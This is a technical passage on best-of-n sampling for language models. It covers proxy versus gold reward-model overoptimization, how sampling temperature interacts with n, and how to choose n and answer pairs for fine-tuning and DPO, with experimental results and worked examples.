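For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain across ten training-set sizes, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80% for √M and 57% for M. These results clearly rule out √M and M, but the first two fit almost equally well. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, ln M only rises from 6.4 to 12.6, and over that range the curves of √log M and log M, scaled to meet at both ends, differ by at most about 4% of the total rise. When the labels were noisy, log M fitted slightly better, explaining 95.4% of the variation against 95.1%. With the two larger proxies and clean labels, √log M fitted significantly better.

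Either way, the returns to data diminish quickly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by 40%. The fitted lines also include a constant, so the measured rise may differ.

These fits describe the height of the peak but not the n at which it occurs, so the experiment leaves the advice about K largely untested. The measured height is also inexact. If a proxy's gold score was still rising at n = 8,192, its true peak would be higher than the one recorded. But choosing the best n on the same 128 prompts used to report the result inflates the measured peak slightly, as in the optimizer's curse.

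It is also unclear how much of the trend comes from the number of comparisons, because prompt variety and training length increased along with M. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest training set covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The proxies made one pass over the data in batches of 600, so the network was updated once on the smallest set and 500 times on the largest. The earlier finding that repeated passes achieve little suggests that longer training alone does not explain the trend, but that test stopped at four passes over 2,000 comparisons.

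### Mistakes that a gold model hides

A gold model also makes mistakes, and an example from Gao and colleagues shows how they can distort a curve. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10, their 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", the standard answer, and the gold score was 0.48. At n = 100, the proxy picked a rambling description of a tornado, and the gold score fell to −0.34. At n = 30,000, it picked a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. On this prompt, the gold curve therefore ends at its highest point even though the final answer is wrong.

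In these experiments, the proxy learns from the gold model's labels, so it also learns the gold model's mistakes, and an answer that exploits a shared mistake counts as a real improvement. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is the gap between their labels and what people actually want, and they warn that reward models tend to resemble one another. Aouad and colleagues took their gold and proxy models from different families, which should reduce the resemblance due to pretraining but doesn't stop the proxy from learning mistakes through the labels.

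The labels are also more consistent than human ones, because the answer with the higher gold-model score always wins. To test the effect of noisier labels, Aouad and colleagues drew them at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, which reversed about a third of them. The trend remained, but the fit was looser. Neither experiment included a consistent human bias towards long or fluent answers, which would do more harm than random reversals.

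Shared mistakes and clean labels both make a large n look safer than it would be under human judgement. The weakness of the 2022 proxies makes a large n look riskier. Most were far smaller than the gold model, and a developer today would use a much more capable reward model than one with 12 million parameters. Their turning points are therefore a poor guide to current practice, and the shape of the curve is more useful.

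Some direct evidence supports using a reward model as a judge. Nakano and colleagues trained a second reward model on separate human comparisons, and it predicted how often people would prefer best-of-n answers to unselected ones. Its predictions were less reliable for models trained by reinforcement learning. The result only partly supports the gold-model design, because the second reward model was trained on human judgments rather than another model's.

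### Current reward models and answer keys

Experiments on tasks with an answer key avoid these problems. Several from 2025 and 2026 used recent reward models, and their results differ on whether accuracy falls as n grows.

*From Curiosity to Caution* reports some of the steepest declines in true quality. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered questions from GSM8K, MATH-500 (which is harder) and BigBench-Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks). A small reward model trained on OASST, a public set of human-rated conversations, selected among its answers.

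| Task | Highest accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% |

With two recent Skywork reward models, of 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, accuracy on GSM8K also rose and then fell as n increased. In one example from *From Curiosity to Caution*, the top-scoring answer out of 1,000 was long, orderly and wrong, and it didn't give the final number in the required format. Some of the measured decline may therefore come from formatting errors rather than worse reasoning.

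Gui and colleagues used the same two mathematics benchmarks and found no clear decline. They drew 256 answers per problem from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and scored them with four reward models. None of the eight curves fell by more than chance could explain. With a 4-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, accuracy on MATH-500 was highest at n = 256. The two experiments differ in the model that wrote the answers, the reward models and the largest n, so we can't say which difference matters most, though the larger reward models are a plausible reason for the different results.

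They also found that a change in input format can make accuracy decline at large n. When the reward model Tulu-3 8B saw each MATH-500 answer without its question, the best n dropped from 64 to 4, and accuracy at n = 256 was 6 percentage points below the peak. When they hid the question but kept the usual chat layout, the drop was only 0.8 points, which is within the noise, so the missing question was not the whole cause. A developer whose scoring code formats conversations wrongly could therefore see a false turning point and blame the reward model.

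Gui and colleagues also used a public dataset with 32 answers per prompt from each of four language models. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, for 65 combinations. In 59 of them, the top eighth of answers by score was at least as accurate as the average answer. The six exceptions were all on MBPP+, a set of short Python programming problems. There, Eurus-RM-7B did best at n = 2 and had lost 5.9 points by n = 32. Three other reward models made results worse already at n = 2. By n = 32, InternLM2-7B had lost 17.1 points, Starling-7B 16.5 and Nemotron-340B 7.6. Nemotron-340B has 340 billion parameters, so even a large reward model can be unsuited to a task.

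These pools stop at 32 or 256 answers, and a curve that is still rising at that point may fall with more answers. Much larger pools exist for mathematics and programming. In the 10,000-answer pools described earlier, Yano and colleagues found that accuracy often rose more slowly than it would have with a perfect scorer, and in some settings it levelled off or fell. Declines were especially common with the reward model RAMO.

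Based on the answer-key results, a fall in true quality before n = 64 looks uncommon for a competent reward model on mathematics, but possible on code or with a small reward model. The turning point depends on the combination of reward model, language model and task, so an n taken from one paper may not suit a different combination.

### What averages and small human tests miss

Nearly all these results are averages over prompts, and an average can rise while a particular kind of failure becomes more common. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025), which used 1,000 prompts made from film reviews, the average true reward of the selected answers improved with n, but the number of unacceptable answers that the reward model rated as good rose from 104 at n = 1 to 210 at n = 32.

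That doubling doesn't mean that twice as many answers were unacceptable, because a false acceptance is an unacceptable answer that the reward model rates as good. At n = 1 the reward model rates many answers as bad, including unacceptable ones. At n = 32 nearly every winner has a high score, so an unacceptable winner is much more likely to pass as good. If a developer uses the winners as training data and discards those that score below some threshold, the threshold will remove fewer failures as n grows.

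An average curve also doesn't show how the gold score changes on any particular prompt. On the sponge riddle, the gold score rose, fell and rose again, although the average over many prompts had a single smooth peak. A developer who sets one n for a whole dataset will draw too few samples on some prompts and too many on others, even if that n is the best on average.

Human judgement could settle what answer keys and gold models leave open, but human-judged results at large n are rare, partly because they require so many comparisons. Suppose the win rate over an unselected answer peaks at 68%, and a larger n loses 7% of the gain, as in the last row of the first table, which lowers the win rate to about 67%. People would have to make roughly 17,500 comparisons at each of the two values of n for a one-point difference to equal two standard errors. Nakano and colleagues collected about 21,500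 comparisons in their whole project. A few hundred human judgements are enough to detect a collapse like the one on BigBench-Hard, but too few to find where a flat curve peaks.

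## How sampling temperature interacts with n

A developer who raises n should also reconsider the sampling temperature, because the best temperature for generating a single answer is rarely the best for picking one answer out of 64. A higher temperature usually makes the average answer worse because it makes the model more likely to sample unlikely tokens, some of which are mistakes that lead to more mistakes later in the answer. But it also makes the answers differ more, so the best of them may be further above the average.

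### Average quality against spread

Let μ(T) be the mean true reward of answers sampled at temperature T, and σ(T) their standard deviation. In the jointly normal model, the selected answer then has

expected true reward = μ(T) + ρ·σ(T)·m_n,

where m_n is the expected maximum from earlier. The mean counts the same at every n, but the spread counts for more as m_n grows.

Suppose a higher temperature lowers the mean quality of responses by 0.2 and raises the spread from 1 to 1.15. The selected response is then better on average once 0.15·ρ·m_n exceeds 0.2. With a perfect scorer (ρ = 1), m_n has to exceed 1.33, which takes at least 7 samples. With ρ = 0.5, it has to exceed 2.67, which takes about 160.

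| n | Change in true reward, ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.71 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 4 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.12 |
| 16 | +0.06 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| 64 | +0.15 | +0.05 | −0.02 |
| 256 | +0.22 | +0.10 | +0.01 |
| Higher temperature pays from | n = 7 | n = 21 | n ≈ 160 |

At a given n, the best temperature is lower when the reward model is weaker. Raising the temperature lowers the samples' mean quality by the same amount whichever reward model is used, but a weaker model is less able to pick out the better samples that the wider spread produces.

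This conclusion assumes that ρ is the same at both temperatures, and the crossover is very sensitive to that assumption. If the reward model's errors stay the same size while the true spread widens, ρ rises from 0.50 to 0.55, and the higher temperature gives better results from n = 9 instead of n = 160. If the reward model is less accurate on the hotter answers and ρ falls to 0.43, the higher temperature never gives better results. Either could happen, because a more varied pool is easier to rank but also contains stranger answers. A developer can find out which applies by measuring the reward model's accuracy on pairs of answers sampled at each temperature.

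The formula also assumes that the spread widens equally in both directions. Khairi, D'souza and colleagues (2025), in *When Life Gives You Samples*, found that it widened more at the bottom. They drew five answers per prompt from Aya Expanse 8B, an open multilingual model, and compared them with the greedy answer, which the model produces at temperature zero by always choosing the most likely token. On open-ended English prompts, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 0.7 increased the best answer's lead over the greedy one from 31% to 39%, as scored by a reward model, and the worst answer's shortfall from 42% to 51%. In the other six languages, the lead grew from 50% to 56% and the shortfall from 53% to 65%. Making the worst answers worse doesn't help best-of-n, so a rise in σ(T) overstates the benefit of a higher temperature.

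### Repeated candidates

At a low temperature, the model may write the same answer again and again. The effective n, meaning the number of different answers in the pool, is then smaller than the nominal n. If the model gives answer i with probability p_i, the expected number of different answers is

effective n = Σ (1 − (1 − p_i)^n).

Suppose a question has one-token answers, and at a temperature of 1 the model gives one answer half the time and each of 50 others 1% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the common answer's probability to 98% and reduces each of the others to 0.04%.

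| Nominal n | Different answers at T = 1 | Different answers at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| 16 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| 64 | 24.7 | 2.2 |

Drawing 64 samples at the lower temperature gives fewer different answers than drawing four at the higher one. *CarBoN* (2025), a paper on adjusting the sampling settings for each problem, compares this to buying 100 lottery tickets with the same number.

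Long answers rarely match word for word, but at a low temperature they may differ only in phrasing. The number of distinct answers is then high even though σ(T) is small. The formula for expected true reward already includes the loss from similar answers through σ(T), so reducing n as well would count that loss twice.

Repeated answers offer some protection against reward-model error. If a pool contains only two different answers, the reward model has only two chances to greatly overrate an answer. Raising the temperature and n together therefore increases the exposure to reward-model error more than the change in n suggests.

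### Why the best temperature rises with n on right-or-wrong tasks

When an answer is either right or wrong, the probability p of a right answer determines both the mean and the spread, so temperature cannot change one independently of the other. With a perfect check, best-of-n succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is highest at the temperature that maximizes p. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) points out that the best temperature for a single problem is therefore the same at every n, but the best temperature for a whole set of problems tends to rise with n.

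Suppose a dataset is half easy problems and half hard ones. At a low temperature, the model solves the easy ones 90% of the time and the hard ones 0.1% of the time. At a higher temperature, the rates are 70% and 2%. With one sample, the low temperature is better, at 45% overall against 36%. With 16 samples, the model solves nearly all the easy problems at either temperature, but overall success is 51% at the low temperature and 64% at the higher one. With 64 samples, the overall rates are 53% and 86%.

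Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, work out which problems matter most to this choice. They define a problem's hardness as

H = −1 / ln(1 − p),

the number of samples that gives a 63% chance of at least one right answer. A small percentage change in p changes the success rate by an amount proportional to (n/H)·e^(−n/H), which is largest when H = n. Much easier problems are nearly always solved anyway, and much harder ones nearly never. At n = 16, the problems that matter most have p near 6%, and those with p between about 1% and 18% still have at least 1/e of the maximum effect. At n = 64, the range is about 0.25% to 5%. A developer who moves from 16 samples to 64 should therefore choose the temperature mainly for harder problems.

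These results assume a perfect check of whether an answer is right. With a learned reward model, a right answer also has to outscore the wrong ones, and a higher temperature may produce more varied wrong answers that could outscore it.

### Llama 2's temperature curves

Meta's researchers considered temperature and n together when developing the Llama 2 chat models in 2023. They drew up to 100 answers per prompt at several temperatures and plotted the highest reward-model score in each pool. For a model that had already been through RLHF, the best temperature was between 1.2 and 1.3 when sampling 10 to 100 answers. This temperature shifted between training rounds, so they advised readjusting it as the model changed.

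One plausible reason for such high values is that RLHF had made the model's answers more alike, so restoring variety required a higher temperature. But the researchers measured success by the reward model's own score, which cannot be used to detect overoptimization. A higher temperature can raise the top score simply by making the reward model's errors more varied.

In the worked example, suppose the score is true reward plus an independent error, with ρ = 0.5 at both temperatures. The spread of the scores is then twice that of true reward, so it rises from 2 to 2.3. Raising the temperature improves the top score once 0.3·m_n exceeds 0.2, which happens at n = 3, but it doesn't improve true reward until about n = 160. Between those two values, a developer who went by the score would choose the wrong temperature.

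Llama 2's values of 1.2 to 1.3 are therefore no guide to the best temperature for true quality, or for a different model.

### Experiments judged by something other than the selecting model

In *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, Du, Yang and Welleck (2025) used unit tests as a perfect scorer. They had 13 models write 256 programs for each of 100 short Python problems at each temperature, and measured accuracy at n = 128. They also tested 13 models on 200 competition mathematics problems with majority voting, which takes the most common final answer and needs no scorer. The table gives the average accuracy lost, in percentage points, by using one fixed temperature instead of each model's best one.

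| Temperature | Loss on Python problems, best-of-128 with unit tests | Loss on mathematics, majority vote of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| 0.3 | 10.7 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| 1.1 | 4.2 | 7.2 |

With unit tests, setting the temperature too low hurt results far more than setting it slightly too high. Bad programs do no harm if the tests reject them all, but wrong answers can win a majority vote. The two columns come from different tasks, but Du and colleagues also compared best-of-n and majority voting on mathematics alone, and set the temperature 0.1 higher for best-of-n.

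The best temperature also depended on the model. For 128 samples, the suggested range is about 0.9 to 1.1 for models fine-tuned on the task and 0.5 to 0.7 for general-purpose models. In the mathematics tests, the best range rose with n but changed little beyond 32 samples.

One proposed method sets the temperature without labelled answers. It measures the language model's average uncertainty about the next token at increasing temperatures. This uncertainty grows slowly until errors start to compound, then rises sharply. The method chooses the temperature at which the logarithm of the uncertainty begins to curve upwards, and adds 0.1 for best-of-n. On the Python problems, this came within about 0.6 points of each model's best result, on average. The method doesn't account for the quality of the reward model, so a developer with a weak reward model has reason to use a lower temperature.

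*CarBoN* tested a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the 500 problems of MATH-500 at 16 temperatures from 0.1 to 1.6, using a reward model to pick the winning answers and an answer key to grade them. Lower temperatures gave higher accuracy at every n up to 64, although the lowest settings gained little from extra samples, and accuracy collapsed at 1.6. This fits the prediction that the best temperature is lower when the reward model is imperfect, but results from one small model on one benchmark can't show how much of the effect comes from the reward model's weakness and how much from the Llama model's.

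*CarBoN* also reports that the best temperature rises with n, on weaker evidence. Its method draws half of the samples at 0.8, fits a new temperature to the highest-scoring ones, and draws the other half at that temperature. The fitted temperature rose with both n and problem difficulty. But changing only the temperature in this way had no consistent effect on accuracy. Compared with drawing every sample at 0.8, it changed the Llama model's accuracy from 45.8% to 47.6% at n = 16, from 49.4% to 48.4% at n = 64, and from 50.0% to 50.4% at n = 256. On 500 problems, differences this small could be due to chance.

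Khairi and colleagues found that temperatures of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 gave similar results at n = 5 across tasks that included open-ended writing, mathematics and translation. The best answer's lead over the greedy answer was 48%, 47% and 45%, respectively.

### Mixing temperatures

A developer can spread the n samples over several temperatures instead of choosing one. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, drew 1,024 answers per problem at each of 12 temperatures from four Qwen3 models. Across five benchmarks, the share of problems with at least one right answer was 7.3 percentage points higher with all of these answers than with 1,024 answers at a temperature of 0.6 alone.

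That comparison gives the mixture about 12 times as many samples. In a fairer test on a 30-problem mathematics competition, they drew 13,312 answers for each problem at one temperature. After they discarded lucky guesses, these answers solved no more problems than 1,024 had. Spreading the same number of samples over several temperatures solved two more. Some of the apparent specialization may still be due to chance. On one problem, two of 1,024 answers were right at temperature 0.7 and none at 0.9, but if the true rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, a set of 1,024 answers would still have a 14% chance of containing no right ones.

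Orly and colleagues explain why mixing temperatures usually adds little. If two equally common kinds of hard problem have different best temperatures, giving half the samples to each temperature is roughly like halving p on each kind. A single compromise temperature is better unless it reduces p by more than half. They tested four models on programming, mathematics and social-reasoning questions, typically with 1,500 answers at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. The best possible mixture beat any fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of n, but most of that advantage disappeared once they tuned the single temperature to n. Spreading samples evenly over temperatures did only slightly worse than tuning a single one, so it is reasonable when tuning is impractical.

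Including the greedy answer in the pool is a hedge that takes less compute. Khairi and colleagues replaced one of five samples with it, had a language model choose among the five by comparing pairs, and used GPT-4o to judge the winners. The replacement raised the win-rate margin over the greedy answer by 1.7 points in languages other than English. The selector chose the greedy answer 35% of the time, against 20% by chance, so it was often the best of the five.

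### Truncation and answers from several models

Top-p truncation keeps the most likely next tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales those probabilities to sum to one. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 6% and 4%. With top-p at 0.95, the model keeps the first three and drops the fourth. At a temperature of 2, the fourth token's probability rises to about 12%, and the model keeps all four at the same top-p. The two settings therefore need tuning together. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used a typical combination for best-of-16, with a temperature of 1 and top-p of 0.95, but did not vary it.

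Khairi and colleagues measured the effect of a related method, min-p, which drops tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. When a reward model chose among five answers and GPT-4o judged the results, min-p raised the win-rate margin over the greedy answer from 5.1 to 12.4 points on their multilingual development prompts. Dropping these tokens seems to preserve much of the variety while limiting the damage to the average answer.

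A pool can also combine answers from several models. Suppose two models are equally good overall, each with a spread of 1, but on any given prompt one of them is better by 1. With a perfect scorer, 16 answers from one model give an average gain of 1.77. Eight answers from each give at least 0.5 + 1.42 = 1.92, because the better model's eight answers alone would give that gain. An imperfect reward model may instead favour one model's style on every prompt. In *Scaling LLM Inference Efficiently with Optimized Sample Compute Allocation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) learn from data which models and temperatures to use and how many samples to take from each.

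### What the trained model learns from the temperature

All the experiments described here from 2025 onward evaluated the selected answers but did not train a model on them. The sampling temperature is part of the reference policy, so it also affects what a model learns from those answers. Fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce them when it samples at a temperature of 1, so the model learns the effect of the original sampling temperature along with the reward model's choices.

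In the earlier 80/20 example, sampling at temperature 0.5 makes the two tokens appear in the training data at 94% and 6%, even if selection is random. If the model learns those proportions and the developer samples at 0.5 again, the next round's data contain them at 99.6% and 0.4%. After a few such rounds, the model's answers have almost no variety left for best-of-n to select from. A high temperature has the opposite effect, making unlikely tokens more common. Because selection works on whole answers, any stray tokens in a selected answer also enter the training data, and the model learns to produce them.

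Truncation also shifts the model's distribution, and the formula based on n leaves this shift out. If every token offered the four choices above, removing the fourth would shift the distribution by 0.04 nats per token, or about 4 nats over 100 tokens, which is more than the 3.17 nats from best-of-64.

A developer can separate these effects with the control described at the start, a second copy of the model trained on randomly chosen answers from the same pool. Both copies learn from answers sampled with the same temperature and truncation, so any difference between them comes from selection. If the random copy also beats the original model, some of the improvement came from the sampling settings or the extra training, and a larger n would not increase that part.

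## Choosing n for training data

A chat service that shows users the best of n answers has to generate n answers for every request. A developer who trains a model on the best answers generates n answers per training prompt once, and the trained model then answers each request with a single sample. With 10,000 prompts at n = 16, the training data requires generating 160,000 answers. Live best-of-16 generates 15 more answers per request than the trained model, so training needs less total generation after about 10,700 requests, provided that the trained model imitates best-of-16 well. At n = 64, the threshold is about 10,200 requests, because live selection also generates more answers per request.

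The same samples can also be used to train several models. Meta's researchers sampled only from the largest Llama 2 chat model, which has 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuned the smaller ones on its highest-scoring responses. A large n is therefore easier to justify for training data than for live use. The stronger reasons to limit n are what the model learns from the selected responses and what else the same compute could do.

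### Errors that become habits

Suppose the reward model slightly overrates answers that end with an offer of further help, so that this trait has a correlation of 0.05 with the score. By the same derivation as for length, the answers that best-of-16 selects have 0.05 × 1.77, or about 0.09, standard deviations more of the trait than average. Nobody would notice this on a single prompt, because the winner has more of the trait than average only about 53.5% of the time. Over 10,000 prompts, however, chance moves the average of an unrelated trait by only about 0.01 standard deviations, so the bias is nine times as large as the noise. Fine-tuning fits the averages in its data, so the model will learn this bias, and another round of selection with the same reward model will add to it.

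Isolated errors have no common direction, so their effects on the style the model learns mostly cancel. But adding prompts won't recover the 0.52σ lost to random error at n = 16 in the worked example, or correct a wrong date in a kept answer. A model that makes several passes over a small dataset may memorize that date.

Training can also damage abilities that the reward model doesn't score. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, measured this with OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model. In each round they drew 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, kept the top-scoring answer to each prompt and fine-tuned the current model on the answers they kept. As the reward rose over successive rounds, performance on reading comprehension and French-to-English translation kept falling, while performance on common-sense questions rose and then fell. Averaging the model's weights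 from before and after this training was usually the most effective of the remedies they tried.

The experiment kept n at 32, so it shows the effect of adding rounds but not of changing n. Adding rounds and raising n are related, since two rounds of best-of-32 select as strongly as one round of best-of-1,024 if the model imitates the winning samples perfectly.

The Llama 2 researchers saw a similar loss when they trained one version only on the highest-scoring answers from the version before it. The new version became worse at writing poems that rhyme. Adding the best answers from all earlier versions fixed the problem, though they published no figures for this. Using best-of-n at inference time cannot cause such forgetting because it doesn't change the model's weights.

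### More prompts or more answers per prompt

A budget of 100,000 generated answers can cover 10,000 prompts at n = 10 or about 1,560 prompts at n = 64. The table reuses the worked example, in which half of the error variance comes from a preference for length and unselected answers average 200 words.

| n | Prompts | True gain of the kept answers | Average length of the kept answers | Chance drift of an unrelated trait |
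|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25,000 | 0.73σ | 231 words | 0.006 SD |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1.09σ | 246 words | 0.010 SD |
| 16 | 6,250 | 1.25σ | 253 words | 0.013 SD |
| 64 | 1,560 | 1.66σ | 270 words | 0.025 SD |

Going from n = 10 to n = 64 increases each kept answer's improvement over an unselected one by about 50%, but leaves the developer with 84% fewer answers. The smaller dataset also covers fewer subjects and kinds of request, and its answers show more of the length bias and the accidental quirks.

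In this model, n sets the target and the number of prompts determines how closely training can approach it. A model that imitated best-of-2 perfectly would gain only 0.40σ, however many prompts it was trained on. A model trained on 1,560 winners at n = 64 has a much higher target, but may learn too little from so few examples to get near it.

A rough compromise is to choose the n that maximizes the average gain divided by the effort spent on each kept answer. If finding and checking a prompt takes as much effort as generating c answers, the total effort is n + c and the ratio is proportional to m_n/(n + c). When prompts take no effort, n = 2 and n = 3 tie exactly for the highest ratio. The best n is 7 if a prompt takes as much effort as 10 answers, and about 27 if it takes as much as 100. The reward model's accuracy doesn't affect the best n, because a constant ρ scales the gain equally at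 every n. The ratio counts one large improvement the same as two half as large, so it suits a developer who is still far from having enough data. When prompts are plentiful, it matters more that a small n limits how much the answers can improve.

On tasks with right-or-wrong answers, the choice of n also depends on whether the developer can discard wrong answers. If each answer to a hard problem has a 1% chance of being correct, 10,000 problems at n = 10 yield at least one correct answer for about 960 problems, while 1,560 problems at n = 64 do so for about 740. The wider dataset is better if the developer can discard the failures. If the developer keeps the top-scoring answer to every problem, 90% of the wider dataset is wrong even with a perfect scorer, compared with 53% of the narrower one. A large n is therefore most useful on hard problems for which the developer cannot reliably discard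 wrong answers.

### What fine-tuning on winners learns

With unlimited data, ordinary fine-tuning on the winning samples would reproduce the best-of-n policy. But real datasets are small, and only a tiny part of the loss reflects selection.

The original model's average loss on best-of-n answers exceeds the best-of-n policy's own loss by exactly the KL divergence between them, which is 1.20 nats at n = 8. Suppose the answers are 200 tokens long and the original model's loss on them is 1 nat per token. Learning the selection perfectly would then reduce the loss from 200 nats to 198.8. The remaining loss comes from wording that varies randomly even under the best-of-8 policy. At n = 64, each winner carries a stronger signal, but the possible reduction is 3.17 nats, still less than 2% of the loss.

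This helps explain why Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch saw only marginal improvement when they fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on best-of-8 winners. They call the approach valid in theory but inefficient with data. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) reports that fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on correct solutions to LeetCode programming problems lowered its average test pass rate from 20.9% to 18.8%. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which also learned from worse solutions, raised it to 30.2%.

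### Using the losing answers

BoNBoN, the training method that Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch propose, uses the lowest-scoring answer in each pool as well as the winner.

Let h be the logarithm of how many times likelier the trained model makes an answer than the reference policy does. If the trained model matched best-of-n exactly, an answer at score percentile u would have h = ln n + (n − 1)·ln u. The average of ln u is −1/n for the best of n answers and −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) for the worst. Subtracting gives the average gap in h between the winner and the loser:

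gap = (n − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)).

BoNBoN trains the model towards this gap by penalizing the squared difference between the model's actual gap and the target. It therefore doesn't require a search for a good value of the setting that controls how far the model may move in similar methods.

| n | Average h of the winner | Average h of the loser | Target gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | −4.9 | 5.5 |
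| 8 | 1.2 | −16.9 | 18.2 |
| 16 | 1.8 | −47.9 | 49.8 |
| 64 | 3.2 | −294.7 | 297.9 |

Nearly all of the gap between the winner and the loser comes from the loser. Best-of-64 makes a typical winner about 24 times as likely as before, but it makes the worst of 64 answers almost impossible. As n grows, the model learns more about what to avoid from a best-and-worst pair.

With the squared penalty alone, a model can widen the gap by making both answers less likely, as long as the loser's probability falls further. In these experiments, the lost probability tended to go to very long answers. BoNBoN therefore adds the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the winner, weighted so that the penalty and this loss contribute about equally.

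Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch tested the method on dialogue and on summarizing forum posts, with n = 8 throughout. In dialogue, the trained model beat the reference model about 85% of the time, close to the 89% that best-of-8 sampling at inference time would achieve. When other pairwise methods reached a similar win rate, their answers were often nearly twice as long as before training. Training on the best and worst of eight newly sampled answers also worked much better than training on the original datasets' pairs, which other models had written.

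The same reward model selected the answers and judged the results, so the test could not detect overoptimization. The test supports using the answers that were not selected, but it does not show whether n = 8 is better than 4 or 64.

### When the worst answer is too bad

DPO is the most common way to train on such pairs. It treats β·h as an answer's score, where β is a number the developer chooses, and applies the Bradley-Terry formula and loss from earlier to each pair. The language model learns directly from which answer was preferred. Usually, a reward model scores n answers, and the developer trains on the pair with the highest and lowest scores.

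In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested what happens to this recipe as n grows. They used two versions each of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, one they had fine-tuned on public chat data and one instruction-tuned by the model's developer. The models answered prompts from the public UltraFeedback collection at a temperature of 0.8, with n ranging from 5 to 200, and a reward model called ArmoRM scored the answers. After DPO, the researchers tested each model on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers to 805 questions against those of a fixed competitor. They relied mainly on the length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers.

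More samples did not reliably help any of the four models. Results for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B fluctuated in similar ways. The instruction-tuned Mistral improved slightly before declining. The instruction-tuned Llama declined most clearly. Its length-controlled win rate was 45.2% at n = 5, 46.9% at n = 20 and 43.0% at n = 60. In an extra test at n = 400, which required 80 times as many answers as n = 5, it was 42.0%.

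To find the cause, Xiao and colleagues varied the chosen and rejected answers separately. For each prompt, they scored 200 answers with the reward model and calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores. They then took the answers with scores nearest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ, along with the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. These seven answers form 21 pairs, so the researchers trained 21 versions of each model, 84 in all. The best results generally came from pairing a rejected answer near μ − 2σ with a chosen answer that was either the highest-scoring or near μ + 2σ.

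The test with 400 answers per prompt shows most clearly how much the results depend on the rejected answer. These are the length-controlled win rates of the instruction-tuned Llama, which scored 23.8% before training.

| Rejected answer | Chosen answer: highest of 400 | Chosen answer: near μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 400 | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| Near μ − 2σ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| Near μ − σ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
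| Near μ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| Near μ + σ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| Near μ + 2σ | 28.4% | – |

Using an answer near μ − 2σ as the loser, instead of the lowest-scoring one, raised the win rate by seven points with the same winners. Choosing a less extreme winner while keeping the lowest-scoring loser did not help. The win rate therefore fell at large n mainly because of the losers. If the winner's curse had made the top answers bad, changing only the losers could not have restored the gain.

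Choosing a rejected answer near μ − 2σ seems to matter less than the paper suggests. When the winner was the highest of 400, rejected answers near μ − σ and near the mean gave almost the same result as those near μ − 2σ. Small differences in the table may also be noise, since Matrenok and colleagues report standard errors of about 1.7 points for ordinary win rates on this benchmark. The safer conclusion is that the rejected answer should be neither the worst nor nearly as good as the winner.

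### Why extreme losers teach so little

Xiao and colleagues suggest that best-and-worst pairs become too easy for the model to separate. DPO's gradient is proportional to 1 − P, where P is the probability that the model assigns to the correct preference. This factor starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.02 once P reaches 98%, so an easy pair soon contributes little to training. In their tests, best-and-worst pairs gave the lowest training loss of the six kinds they tracked, but the resulting models did worse than models trained on pairs with a less extreme rejected response. Their mathematical argument is weaker than this measurement because it puts the reward model's scores into DPO's loss, which contains only the language model's own probabilities.

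A large n may also change which kind of answer is rejected. Suppose 0.5% of a model's answers are broken, for instance by endless repetition. The pool contains at least one of these 2.5% of the time at n = 5, 63% at n = 200 and 87% at n = 400. At the two larger sizes, most training pairs would teach the model to avoid a failure it rarely makes, and few would teach it to tell a decent answer from a good one. This is a guess about the experiment, but it would explain why the results drop so sharply between μ − 2σ and the minimum, even though the lowest of 200 normally distributed scores is only about 2.7σ below the mean.

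The reward model's errors also affect both the winner and the loser. The lowest score tends to understate an answer's quality for the same reason that the highest overstates it, so half of the score gap in the worked example is error. A bias towards length makes the winner longer and the loser shorter. The best of 64 answers averages 270 words and the worst 130, so DPO learns from pairs that differ by about 140 words, compared with about 70 at n = 5. However, length cannot fully explain the decline that Xiao and colleagues found, because they also saw it in the length-controlled results.

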